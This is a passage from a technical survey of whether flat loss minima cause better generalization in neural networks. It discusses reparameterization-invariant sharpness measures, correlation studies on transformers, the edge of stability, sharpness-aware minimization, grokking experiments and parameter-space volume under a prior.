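da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, propose a measure without this defect. They treat all parameter settings that a symmetry connects as a single point, which turns parameter space into a smaller curved space called a quotient manifold. A geodesic is the curved-space counterpart of a straight line. Geodesic sharpness looks at the loss within a ball whose radius is measured along geodesics in the quotient. The two settings in the example are the same point there, so they must have the same sharpness.

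Exact geodesics are hard to compute, so da Silva and colleagues approximate them. The simplest approximation recovers existing forms of adaptive sharpness, but they report that the higher-order terms are crucial. With those terms included, they find that a strong correlation with generalization reappears in text and image transformers, and in simple networks on artificial data. This is the best evidence that part of the problem with transformers lies in the measurement. The method doesn't correct for confidence, because making a classifier more confident changes its probabilities and so isn't a symmetry. It also can't remove symmetries that aren't already known.

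### Fisher-based sharpness

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, which supplied some of the batch-size results earlier, offers a more general solution:

S = tr(G⁻¹H)

G is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to each small change in the parameters. It is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of a label drawn from the network's own predictions. G is one choice of the metric that Kristiadi and colleagues said must be explicit. A change of coordinates affects G and H in the same way at a minimum of the loss, so its effect cancels.

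The inverse of the Fisher matrix G exists only if moving the parameters in every direction changes the predictions, and the paper assumes this. But rescaling a ReLU network moves the parameters continuously without changing any prediction, so G is singular in exactly the networks for which Dinh and colleagues raised their objection. In the two-weight network, with squared error and the output read as the mean of a normal distribution of variance 1, G has diagonal entries b² and a² and off-diagonal entries ab. Its determinant is a²b² − a²b² = 0.

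If we ignore the directions in which G is zero, S at a solution of the two-weight network is just the number of remaining directions, because G and H are the same matrix there. It equals 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), as a measure that survives rescaling should, but it would also equal 1 if the target were 12 or 1,000. S also reduces to this count with squared error whenever a network fits every example exactly, and in logistic regression even without a perfect fit. The logistic regressions that Granziol trained with different amounts of weight decay would all get the same score, so S couldn't predict the differences in their accuracy.

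In practice, the paper keeps only the diagonals and adds a small constant λ to avoid dividing by zero:

Ŝ = Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ / (Gᵢᵢ + λ)

This version always has a value, but it is only roughly invariant. On MNIST it was about 500 times the ordinary trace at all three batch sizes, so dividing by the Fisher matrix made almost no difference to the comparison. On CIFAR-10 the two measures ranked the solutions of SGD and Adam, a widely used adaptive optimizer, in opposite orders. Adam's solution was flatter by the Fisher measure (227,000 against 386,000 for SGD) but sharper by the trace (1,158 against 826). Adam's accuracy was slightly lower (79.4% against 80.3%), so the ordinary trace happened to rank the two correctly.

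Among the learning rates tested on CIFAR-10, the one that gave the lowest Fisher-based sharpness also gave the worst accuracy. A learning rate of 0.1 gave a sharpness of 95,000 and an accuracy of 60.9%, while 0.01 gave 386,000 and 80.7%. The paper attributes this to unstable training. It also derives an upper bound on the generalization gap and concludes from it that flatter solutions generalize better, but the printed formula has sharpness in the denominator, so the bound shrinks as sharpness grows.

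| Measure | Changes that don't affect it | Changes that do affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive sharpness | Rescaling layers or units, reordering units | Confidence (unless the logits are normalized), mixing queries and keys, shifting all classifier rows |
| Relative flatness, exact | Rescaling layers and most units, shifting all classifier rows | Confidence, choice of layer, rescaling the feature units (unless standardized) |
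| Geodesic sharpness | The symmetries used to construct it, including those of attention | Confidence, any symmetry left out |
| Fisher-based, exact | Smooth changes of coordinates, if the Fisher matrix is invertible | Has no value for networks with continuous symmetries |
| Fisher-based, diagonal | Reordering units, rescaling (roughly) | Mixing of weights, choice of λ |

### Early correlation studies

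To test whether a sharpness measure predicts test error, researchers train many networks, rank them by sharpness and by test error, and compare the two rankings, often with Kendall's rank correlation. This is the number of pairs of networks in which the sharper one has the higher test error, minus the number in which it doesn't, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. At 0.5, the sharper network has the higher test error in three pairs out of four.

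In the most influential early study, Jiang and colleagues (2020) trained a large set of networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, using many different training settings, and found a strong correlation between sharpness and generalization. Petzka and colleagues note that flatness measures did better in that study than measures based on the size of the weights, the margin between classes or the course of optimization.

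Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) objected that this way of scoring could hide failures, because a measure might rank networks correctly under most changes of settings, reverse the order under one, and still get a good overall score. They argued for judging a measure by how robust it is across conditions.

Newer measures did well on similar tests. Petzka and colleagues trained 110 copies of LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with different starting weights, learning rates, batch sizes and optimizers. Relative flatness correlated with the generalization gap more strongly than the trace, the length of the weight vector or the best flatness measure from Jiang's study. The Fisher–Rao norm, which combines the weights with the Fisher matrix, had the weakest correlation, although it was the only competing measure that rescaling doesn't affect. Evidently, a measure can be invariant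 to rescaling and still predict the generalization gap poorly.

### Vision transformers, CLIP and BERT

Andriushchenko and colleagues asked whether these results carry over to larger models. They compared only networks with the same architecture and measured sharpness on the same training examples, since otherwise the networks would belong to different loss landscapes. They looked for a high correlation between sharpness and test error or, failing that, good performance by the flattest models.

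The first experiment examined 56 vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them with attention. The models were trained from scratch on ImageNet with different amounts of augmentation, weight decay and dropout (switching off parts of the network at random). Their test errors varied widely, from 21.8% to 37.2%. With logit normalization, the rank correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero. Adaptive sharpness separated the models trained with dropout from those trained without it, but this split didn't correspond to differences in test error. Without logit normalization, the correlation was negative, so the flattest models tended to have the highest error.

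The same models were also tested on artistic renderings, sketches and photographs selected for being hard to classify. Among models trained with dropout, and among those trained without it, more weight decay fairly consistently went with lower error on these images, but sharpness did not reflect this trend.

The next test used 72 versions of CLIP, an image model pretrained on a far larger collection than ImageNet. They were the base model and 71 versions fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. Adaptive sharpness didn't predict their error on ImageNet, and flatter versions did consistently worse on the three unfamiliar kinds of image. The learning rate may explain the worse results. Large learning rates led to flatter solutions, but they also did more to change the pretrained features that made the model robust to unfamiliar images.

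The third set was 50 copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI that differed only in their random seeds. They had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary MNLI data, but their error on the HANS pairs with shared words ranged from 45% to 95%. No correlation between sharpness and error exceeded 0.04. Juneja and colleagues had already found that a simpler sharpness measure predicted HANS scores much less accurately than barriers did, and correcting for rescaling evidently doesn't make sharpness as good a predictor as barriers.

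These large models had not all fitted their training data closely, so the slope of the loss around them may have outweighed its curvature. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. They tried twelve definitions of sharpness. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation, adaptive sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all ResNets, the correlation was only 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another. The vision transformers showed no strong positive correlation, even within groups with the same augmentation, and without logit normalization the correlation was −0.68.

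Sharpness and test error can be perfectly correlated within groups of networks but negatively correlated overall. Suppose three networks trained without augmentation have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and test errors of 10%, 11% and 12%. Three others trained with augmentation have sharpness 4, 5 and 6 and errors of 5%, 6% and 7%. Within each group, the sharper network always has the higher error. Across all six networks, this is true of 6 of the 15 pairs and reversed in the other 9, so the overall Kendall correlation is −0.2.

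Sharpness in the CIFAR-10 networks tracked the learning rate, with higher rates giving lower adaptive sharpness, especially within groups. Andriushchenko and colleagues add that batch size, momentum and sometimes weight decay also affect the amount of noise in SGD, as the learning rate does. A study that varies all of them may therefore test only a single trend, even if it looks broad. If more noise happens to improve generalization in that setting, sharpness will appear to predict generalization.

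They also show that the right measure depends on the data, using networks simple enough to solve exactly. Each network's prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, where each coefficient is a product of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. After a suitable correction for rescaling, average-case sharpness is the sum of the |βᵢ|, and worst-case sharpness is the largest |βᵢ|. A solution with coefficients (3, 0, 0) is therefore flatter than one with (2, 2, 2) by the average-case measure (3 versus 6), but sharper by the worst-case measure (3 versus 2). The average-case measure is the better guide when only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure is better when all matter about equally. In 200 such networks trained on a problem where 90% of the true coefficients were zero, the average-case measure reached a correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, which is high but imperfect for a measure chosen to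 suit the problem.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Mason-Williams and colleagues removed one source of variation by starting every training method from the same ten sets of initial weights, with the data in the same order. The table gives their averages for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Corrupted images are test images damaged by noise, compression or something similar.

| Training | Test accuracy | Generalization gap (points) | Accuracy on corrupted images | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness (higher is sharper) |
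|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0% | 28.1 | 58.6% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 27.9 | 58.6% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 20.6 | 66.3% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 10.4 | 68.8% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 6.9 | 71.4% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

Ordinary rescaling changes neither measure, yet both rank these methods almost exactly backwards. This is probably partly because a network that has fitted its training images less completely is usually less confident on them, and so looks sharper. Adding the gap to the test accuracy gives a training accuracy of about 100% for the first three rows, 99% with augmentation and 98% with augmentation and SAM. Incomplete fitting can't easily explain the difference between plain training and SAM, since both reached about 100%, though their training losses may still have differed. Mason-Williams and colleagues also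 warn that pooling different architectures can reverse trends, as in the six-network example.

The most favourable recent evidence for adaptive sharpness comes from Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*. Muon is an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a unit and makes updates of about equal size in all directions. Čović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 64 times each with SGD, Adam and two versions of Muon. With a fixed learning rate, adaptive sharpness had a correlation of 0.45 to 0.69 with the generalization gap among runs of the same optimizer, compared with 0.27 to 0.49 for ordinary sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely points follow a straight line, so they aren't comparable with the rank correlations above. Their squares show that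 adaptive sharpness accounted for 20% to 48% of the variation in the gap.

The relationship did not hold across optimizers. At a fixed learning rate, Adam's solutions were on average more than twice as sharp as those of one Muon version (0.0193 against 0.0082), but their generalization gap was smaller (4 points against 7). Čović and colleagues conclude that adaptive sharpness removes much of the bias due to scale but may still depend on how the parameters represent the function.

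The correlation also vanished when the learning rate fell steadily to the end of training, which is closer to normal practice. That Muon version's accuracy rose from 90% to 94%, and SGD's from 80% to 92%. The correlation probably vanished partly because the gaps had become almost identical. Their standard deviation within an optimizer was only 0.2 to 0.3 points, leaving little variation to predict. The correlation at a fixed learning rate may partly reflect where each run happened to stop, since the weights keep moving until the last step.

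Zhang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Rényi Sharpness*, report much higher correlations with a measure of a different kind. They take the Hessian of a single layer, divide its eigenvalues by their sum to get proportions pᵢ, and compute how unequal these are:

Rényi sharpness = −(1/(1 − α)) · log Σᵢ pᵢ^α

The order α determines how much weight the large eigenvalues get. Four equal eigenvalues give −1.39, the lowest possible value for four. Proportions of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give −0.50 when α = ½, which counts as sharper. Rescaling a whole layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same number, so their proportions stay the same, but rescaling single units can change the proportions.

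For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the measure's rank correlation with the gap between training and test loss was between 0.59 and 0.78 for individual layers and 0.48 for the whole network. Two forms of adaptive sharpness reached only 0.02 and 0.20 on the same networks. For a vision transformer, the measure's whole-network correlation was 0.68. Each of the measure's correlations is for the α that gave the highest value, so they overstate how well it would predict an unseen gap. Zhang, Sun and Liu do give a rule for choosing between α below and above 1 from the shape of the eigenvalue distribution, and it agreed with the best choice in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. A test on new architectures with α fixed in advance would be more convincing.

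### When a correlation can be trusted

The positive results come mostly from comparisons between networks that share an architecture, a dataset and most of their training method. Under those conditions a correlation between sharpness and test error can be real, but it could also come from something else that varied. If the networks differ in learning rate, sharpness should predict test error better than the learning rate alone. If they differ in augmentation or optimizer, the correlation should hold between the groups as well as within them. The networks should also have similar training loss, or normalized logits, so that the measure doesn't just reflect their confidence.

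Sharpness can be measured with a dozen definitions, several radii and different choices of layers, so some combination will probably correlate with test error by chance. For a fair test, researchers should fix the definition, radius and layers before looking at the test results, and use networks whose errors differ by clearly more than the noise. They should report test error as well as the generalization gap, since a network can have a small gap because it does badly on its training data too.

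Even a careful comparison of this kind supports predictions only about data from the same source. The BERT copies had the same architecture, training data and settings, but their errors on the HANS pairs differed by up to 50 points, and adaptive sharpness predicted almost nothing about which copies would fail.

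## Whether flatter solutions generalize because they are flat

Even where sharpness predicts test error, flatness may not be the cause of lower error. A larger learning rate, for example, might reduce sharpness and test error through separate mechanisms. In that case, reducing sharpness in some other way would not improve test accuracy.

Since rescaling rules out any effect of flatness in a finished network, flatness can matter only by influencing which function training finds. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the training method to favour flatter or sharper solutions while keeping everything else as similar as possible.

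### The edge of stability

On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with learning rate η diverges once the curvature exceeds 2/η, because each step overshoots by more than the last. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained neural networks with gradient descent on the full dataset and tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. While it was below 2/η, it tended to keep rising, which they call progressive sharpening. In a small network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, it rose to the limit of 200. The parameters then began to bounce from side to side along the direction of greatest curvature, further each time, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. But the run did not diverge, and the loss kept falling unevenly while the largest eigenvalue stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues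 called this regime the edge of stability and found it across many architectures and tasks. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) lists later studies of it under SGD, momentum, Adam and SAM.

The two-weight network shows how bouncing can lower the curvature. On the loss ½(ab − 1)², one step of gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by exactly

1 − η²(ab − 1)²

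On the valley floor, where ab = 1, this factor is 1 and nothing changes. Each bounce across the valley brings a² and b² closer together, which reduces the curvature a² + b². With η = 0.1, the curvature limit is 20. A run that starts just off a solution with curvature 21 at first bounces more and more widely while drifting along the valley, then settles where the curvature is about 19. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) gives the same explanation for large networks, where the higher-order terms of the loss turn the oscillation into a slow drift towards lower curvature. Progressive sharpening raises the curvature, so it hovers near the limit.

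The limit is still 2/η when the loss isn't quadratic. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives this by subtracting each update from the next. In one dimension, each step equals the previous step times 1 − ηc, where c is the average curvature between the two points. If the run bounces back and forth by a constant amount, this factor is −1, so c equals 2/η.

*The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) proves that, for the loss ¼x⁴ − ½x², when gradient descent alternates between two points near a minimum, one is flatter than the stability limit (2 divided by the learning rate) and the other is sharper. With a learning rate of 1.1, the limit is about 1.82 and the two curvatures are 0.99 and 2.74. The sharpness at the end of such a run therefore depends on whether it stopped after an odd or an even number of steps.

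At the edge of stability, measured sharpness mostly reflects the learning rate. In one run, Cohen and colleagues waited until the largest eigenvalue had levelled off at 200, then cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300. The eigenvalue immediately began rising and stopped at 300. So if someone trains one network at each learning rate and the flatter one does better on test data, the comparison is between two learning rates. Cohen and colleagues say they don't claim any connection between the largest eigenvalue and generalization.

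The match with 2/η isn't always this close. With a very small learning rate, training can finish before the eigenvalue reaches the limit. With cross-entropy loss, the eigenvalue usually drops at the end of training as the network becomes more confident. Under SGD, the eigenvalue doesn't level off at a fixed value, although learning rate and batch size strongly influence it. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) adds that progressive sharpening happens only if the sharpness starts below the level at which it stabilizes and the learning rate leaves room for it to rise.

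### When SGD moves towards sharper solutions

The noise in SGD can also raise or lower sharpness. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) exactly solved a model in which both happen. The model is a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn. The labels are a fixed linear function of the input plus random noise. If the training inputs vary in every direction, all the solutions compute the same function, but their sharpness, measured by the trace of the Hessian, ranges from a positive minimum to infinity.

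The analysis builds on earlier theory, according to which SGD with a small learning rate η behaves as if it were minimizing the training loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradient. At a solution the gradient over the whole dataset is zero, but label noise still gives each batch a non-zero gradient. The extra term therefore favours solutions where the gradient varies least between batches.

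Fluctuation and sharpness are related but different quantities. Let gⱼ be the gradient of the network's j-th output with respect to the parameters, and let σⱼ² be the variance of the noise in the j-th label. If the noise is independent across outputs, then

sharpness = average of Σⱼ ‖gⱼ‖²

fluctuation = average of Σⱼ σⱼ²‖gⱼ‖²

If every output has the same noise, the fluctuation is proportional to the sharpness, and SGD ends at the flattest solution. If the noise is unequal, outputs with little noise contribute little to the fluctuation, so their gradients can become large.

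Suppose a two-layer network has to copy two independent inputs of variance 1 to two outputs. The flattest solution has a Hessian trace of 8. By Xu and colleagues' formula, SGD reaches this solution if the noise on both labels has the same standard deviation. If one standard deviation is 10 times the other, SGD reaches a solution with a trace of about 19, and if it is 100 times the other, the trace is about 146. All these solutions compute the same function, so their difference in sharpness has no effect on test error.

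This agrees with the earlier result that gradient noise moves the two-weight network to its flattest copy. That network has only one output, so the noise level cannot differ between outputs.

Xu and colleagues also found that unequal label noise led to sharper solutions in nonlinear networks, including recurrent networks and transformers. In a linear network, switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent stopped the sharpening. They suggest unequal noise may be one reason transformers sharpen in training, since words like "the" are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs. Their theory covers only small learning rates and doesn't explain the edge of stability. They say a very large learning rate could suppress the sharpening.

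In the model, the final sharpness doesn't depend on where training starts. Sharpness rises or falls during training depending on whether it starts below or above that final level, so either change is poor evidence that SGD favours sharp or flat solutions.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed SAM as a way to look for flat solutions directly. The aim is to minimize the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights w:

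minimize over w: max L(w + ε), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Finding the worst nearby point exactly would take too long, so SAM approximates it. Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, write out the steps. SAM computes the gradient at w and moves a distance ρ straight uphill:

ε = ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖

It then computes the gradient at w + ε, returns to w, and takes an ordinary step with the new gradient:

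w ← w − η∇L(w + ε)

Each update therefore needs two gradients instead of one. In a one-dimensional bowl of curvature c, at distance x from the bottom, the ordinary gradient is cx and SAM's is c(x + ρ). The extra term, cρ, grows with the curvature.

SAM can also lower sharpness without changing the function. With very small steps, ordinary gradient descent keeps a² − b² constant in the two-weight network, but SAM shrinks it towards zero as long as the loss is above its minimum. This moves the network towards the flattest weights that compute the same function. A drop in sharpness under SAM therefore does not by itself show that SAM selected a different function.

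Foret and colleagues reported that SAM improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and several fine-tuning tasks. This is good evidence that SAM helps, but the improvement might not come from flatness. Deng and Pang trained 900 image classifiers on CIFAR-100 and found that a larger radius generally gave a smaller largest eigenvalue, while test accuracy could fall if the radius was too large. They also derived an upper limit on the largest eigenvalue at solutions where SAM can settle,

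λ_max ≤ (bΓ / 2ρη²)^(1/3)

where b is the batch size and Γ is a limit on the average length of the gradient. If Γ stays the same, doubling the radius lowers this limit by about 21%, and doubling the learning rate lowers it by about 37%. The derivation assumes that the run stays close to a solution, so it can't explain which solution training approaches in the first place.

An older experiment shows more clearly that a flatter solution need not be more accurate. In *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 99% training accuracy, with batches of either 100 or 5,000 images. With small batches, raising the learning rate lowered the largest Hessian eigenvalue and improved test accuracy, as the flatness hypothesis predicts. With large batches, raising the learning rate η still lowered the eigenvalue, which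 stayed close to 2/η, but beyond some point test accuracy stopped improving.

The same pattern appeared with SAM, where increasing the radius lowered the largest eigenvalue at both batch sizes but improved test accuracy only with small batches. With large batches, a larger radius sometimes reduced accuracy slightly. Kaur and colleagues also found that raising the batch size and learning rate together changed the eigenvalue without affecting accuracy, and that batch normalization could improve accuracy without lowering the eigenvalue.

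If a small largest eigenvalue caused good generalization, lowering it should have helped at both batch sizes. These results are strong evidence against that claim, but Kaur and colleagues point out that they may not hold for other measures, such as the trace. In theoretical analyses, SAM with one example per batch tends to minimize the trace, so small batches may have lowered it in a way that large batches did not.

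### Flattest solutions that memorize

In 2023, Wen and colleagues directly tested whether solutions with a small trace generalize. Every input was a list of 30 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the label was the product of the first two. They trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units on 100 examples, using SAM with one example per batch. For each of four slightly different architectures, they also proved either that every solution with the smallest possible trace generalizes or that some do not.

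| Architecture | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Did SAM find one that generalizes? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases (a constant added to each hidden unit's input) | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

Without biases, flatness is enough for generalization on this task. Wen and colleagues proved that a small trace keeps the weights small, and that the test error is then at most roughly the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. With batch normalization, the network that SAM found was also easy to interpret. Its four largest hidden units computed approximately ±x₁ ± x₂ and gave almost no weight to the other 28 inputs.

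A network with biases can have a separate hidden unit for each training example, so that it outputs the right label for those examples and zero for everything else. Wen and colleagues proved that both this memorizing network and one that generalizes perfectly can be as flat as any solution. In their experiment, SAM found a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay did, but SAM's solution generalized much worse.

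With layer normalization, which divides the hidden activations by their overall length, the flattest solutions again include both memorizing and generalizing ones, but this time SAM reached almost perfect test accuracy. A preference for a small trace can't explain this, because it would not favor the generalizing ones. Wen and colleagues conclude that SAM has another effect they have not identified.

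### The dispute over grokking

Grokking is a delayed jump from memorizing the training data to high accuracy on held-out data. The standard example is modular addition, where a network learns to give the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number, such as 97. The network trains on only some of the possible pairs. It may get all of these right early on but need thousands more passes over the data to get the remaining pairs right. This delay lets researchers look for changes that occur as generalization begins.

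In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) argue that a network has to be flat to generalize. They used the upper bound on relative flatness in the final layer that Opazo criticized, where lower values mean a flatter network. The bound stayed high while a two-layer transformer memorized its training pairs, and fell sharply at about the time the transformer began to generalize. Neural collapse, in which the features of each class bunch tightly around one point, began earlier, while the transformer was still memorizing, and preventing it in an image classifier didn't reduce accuracy.

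To test for a causal link, Han and colleagues changed the training loss to reward sharpness:

training loss − λ × relative flatness

Larger values of relative flatness mean sharper solutions, and λ sets the strength of the reward. The networks still reached nearly 100% training accuracy but did worse on validation data.

| Network and data | Ordinary training | Sharpness rewarded throughout |
|---|---|---|
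| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-100 (100 classes of ImageNet) | 42% | 38% |
| TinyBERT, SST-5 (sentiment of film reviews) | 44% | 38% |
| DistilGPT2, SST-5 | 45% | 37% |

When Han and colleagues removed the reward partway through training, validation accuracy rose to about its usual level, and on CIFAR-10 their measure fell from 2,210 to 1.9. They had produced a delay in generalization, much like grokking, in networks that normally generalize without one.

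The recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiments also changed other parts of training. On CIFAR-10, they raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, lowered it gradually during training, and added weight decay. Any of these changes might help a network leave a poor solution.

The reward could also have harmed accuracy for reasons other than sharpness. Han and colleagues fixed feature length to keep training stable, so the network could raise the bound only by enlarging its classifier weights or by becoming less confident.

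One of their own theorems shows how strongly confidence affects the measure. Under complete neural collapse, relative flatness has an upper bound that falls exponentially as the classifier weights grow. With ten classes whose average features lie at distance 1 from their common centre, increasing the scale of the weights from 5 to 20 lowers this bound from about 90 to less than 0.0001 without changing the labels the network assigns.

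Their results with milder settings are hard to reconcile with the claim that flatness is strictly necessary for generalization. When they made the reward ten times weaker on CIFAR-10, the measure stayed high, yet validation accuracy was still just under 78%. With a tighter limit on the classifier weights, the network also stayed sharp and reached about 75%. Han and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion than in their title, calling flatness "potentially necessary". They also acknowledge that encouraging flatness doesn't substantially improve generalization.

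### SAM without weight decay

*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, by Mohnish Harwani, tests whether making a network flatter is enough to cause grokking. Harwani trained transformers with one or two layers on addition modulo 97 and 113, using 30% of the pairs. None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalized, whatever the radius, but 99% of the 200 runs with weight decay did. Most of the runs with weight decay also used SAM. The table gives averages for the one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113.

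| Training method | Runs that generalized | Validation accuracy | Largest eigenvalue | Han and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 0 of 5 | 31% | 0.0021 | 48 |
| SAM only, ρ = 1.25 | 0 of 5 | 42% | 0.000013 | 0.11 |
| Weight decay only | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.055 | 9.2 |
| Weight decay and SAM, ρ = 1 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 1.27 | 2,072 |

The networks trained with SAM alone were the flattest by both measures, so neither kind of flatness is sufficient for generalization. The networks in the last row generalized perfectly despite having by far the highest sharpness in the table, which suggests that flatness isn't necessary either. The values varied a lot between runs, but these differences are very large.

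Confidence probably explains part of the pattern. Even without SAM, the largest eigenvalue was smaller in the memorizing networks than in those trained with weight decay. This fits Granziol's argument that weight decay makes solutions sharper by keeping the outputs small. Harwani notes that Han and colleagues' measure also depends on confidence, and says that for this reason his results "do not necessarily contradict" theirs.

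When Harwani combined SAM, at its best radius, with weight decay, one-layer transformers generalized in 3.4 to 4.0 times fewer passes over the training data than with weight decay alone. For two-layer transformers, the factor was 1.6 to 2.0. SAM computes two gradients per step, so the speedup in computation is at most about half as large, and there is none for the two-layer transformers.

SAM also sped up training on image and text tasks, but it isn't clear that this was grokking. On IMDb film reviews, Harwani counted a network as having grokked once validation accuracy reached 54%, though guessing between the two classes would give about 50%.

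### Equal flatness, different norms

Harwani explains these results with a small network that he can analyse exactly. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units with biases. Its task, also used by Wen and colleagues, is to predict the product of the first two of d inputs, each of which is 1 or −1.

The memorizing network has one hidden unit for each of its n training examples. The unit for example xᵢ has incoming weights rxᵢ, bias −r(d − 1) and outgoing weight yᵢ/r, where r is a positive number that sets the scale. On its own example, the unit's input is rd − r(d − 1) = r, so the network outputs yᵢ. Any other example differs from xᵢ in at least one place, which lowers the unit's input to −r or less, so the unit outputs zero. The network is therefore right on all its training examples and outputs zero on every other example.

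The simplest generalizing network has four units, one for each combination of signs of the first two inputs. The unit for signs z₁ and z₂ has incoming weights rz₁ and rz₂ from those inputs, zero weights from the others, bias −r, and outgoing weight z₁z₂/r. Each input activates exactly one unit, and the network always outputs x₁x₂.

In both networks, each training example activates one unit, with activation r and an outgoing weight of size 1/r. With half the mean squared error as the loss, the trace depends only on these numbers and d:

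tr(H) = r² + (d + 1)/r²

With d = 30 and r = 1, the trace is 32 for both networks, so it can't distinguish them. But with 100 training examples, the sum of the squared weights and biases is 87,200 for the memorizing network and 16 for the generalizing one, so weight decay strongly favours the generalizing network.

The same example shows how SAM could speed up the transition. The memorizing units share no parameters, so the trace is spread equally over n directions, each with curvature tr(H)/n. Gradient descent can settle there if this curvature is below 2/η. In an approximation that Harwani takes from earlier work, SAM behaves as though a curvature c were

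c(1 + γc)

where γ is proportional to the radius ρ. SAM therefore reaches the limit at a lower curvature. In the window between the two limits, gradient descent stays at the memorizing solution but SAM moves away from it.

Suppose η = 0.2, so that the limit is 10, and γ = 0.05. At r = 1, the memorizing network's curvature is 0.32 and both methods can settle there. At r = 0.2, the squared norm has fallen from 87,200 to 5,984 and the curvature has risen to 7.75. Gradient descent is still stable because this is below 10, but SAM's effective curvature is about 10.8, so small errors grow and the network leaves the memorizing solution. In this account, weight decay raises the memorizing solution's curvature by shrinking the weights, and SAM makes that solution unstable sooner than gradient descent would.

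The proof doesn't show that the generalizing network would be stable under SAM. At the same r, the two networks have the same trace, but the generalizing network's is spread less evenly, so its largest eigenvalue is at least as large. At r = 0.2 it is over 18, so even gradient descent would be unstable there. The explanation works only if the two networks reach different scales, which is plausible because the squared norm is smallest at r ≈ 0.18 for the memorizing network and r ≈ 0.76 for the generalizing one. At these scales, the memorizing network's largest eigenvalue is about 9.1, inside the window, and the generalizing network's is typically below 4, where both methods are stable.

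Harwani notes that his analysis uses squared error and an approximation to SAM, and that the same thresholds may not apply to cross-entropy loss, attention, normalization layers or small batches. Modular addition is the only task where he shows that flatness is not enough for generalization, because he can't isolate the effect of weight decay in the image and text tasks. He also suspects that the norm is a proxy for a more general property of a model's capacity. He doesn't claim that networks generalize below one particular norm, because another group used a different optimizer and found solutions to arithmetic tasks that generalize at much higher norms.

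### What remains of the claim that flatness is necessary

The 180 failed runs alone don't refute Han and colleagues' claim, because a condition can be necessary without being sufficient. The sharp networks that generalized do count against it. These include Harwani's runs with both SAM and weight decay, and Han and colleagues' own networks with a weaker reward for sharpness. Defenders of necessity could reply that confidence distorts the bound and that the exact relative flatness might still be low. But the evidence for necessity uses the same bound, so this reply weakens that evidence too.

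Strongly rewarding this measure of sharpness made four networks generalize worse, and in one grokking experiment the measure fell at about the time generalization began. The measure may be a useful sign of that transition when the architecture and training method stay fixed. To show that sharpness itself delays generalization, an experiment would have to raise the curvature while holding the network's confidence and the size of its weights constant. It would also have to show that generalization recovers when the reward is removed and nothing else changes.

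## The share of parameter space that produces a behaviour

Sharpness describes the loss near one solution. Researchers can instead ask how much of the whole parameter space is taken up by settings that produce the same function. The unweighted volume can be infinite (see the section on rescaling), so they weight the space by a probability distribution over the parameters, called a prior. The usual prior is the distribution used to initialize the network's weights.

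### Volume under a prior

The volume of a function f is the probability that parameters drawn from the prior compute it:

P(f) = ∫ 1[θ computes f] · p(θ) dθ

Here p is the density of the prior, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The volume is a probability. A behaviour that many functions share, such as refusing a certain request, also has a volume, which is the probability of drawing any one of those functions from the prior. For classifiers, researchers usually treat two networks as computing the same function if they give the same labels to a fixed list of inputs.

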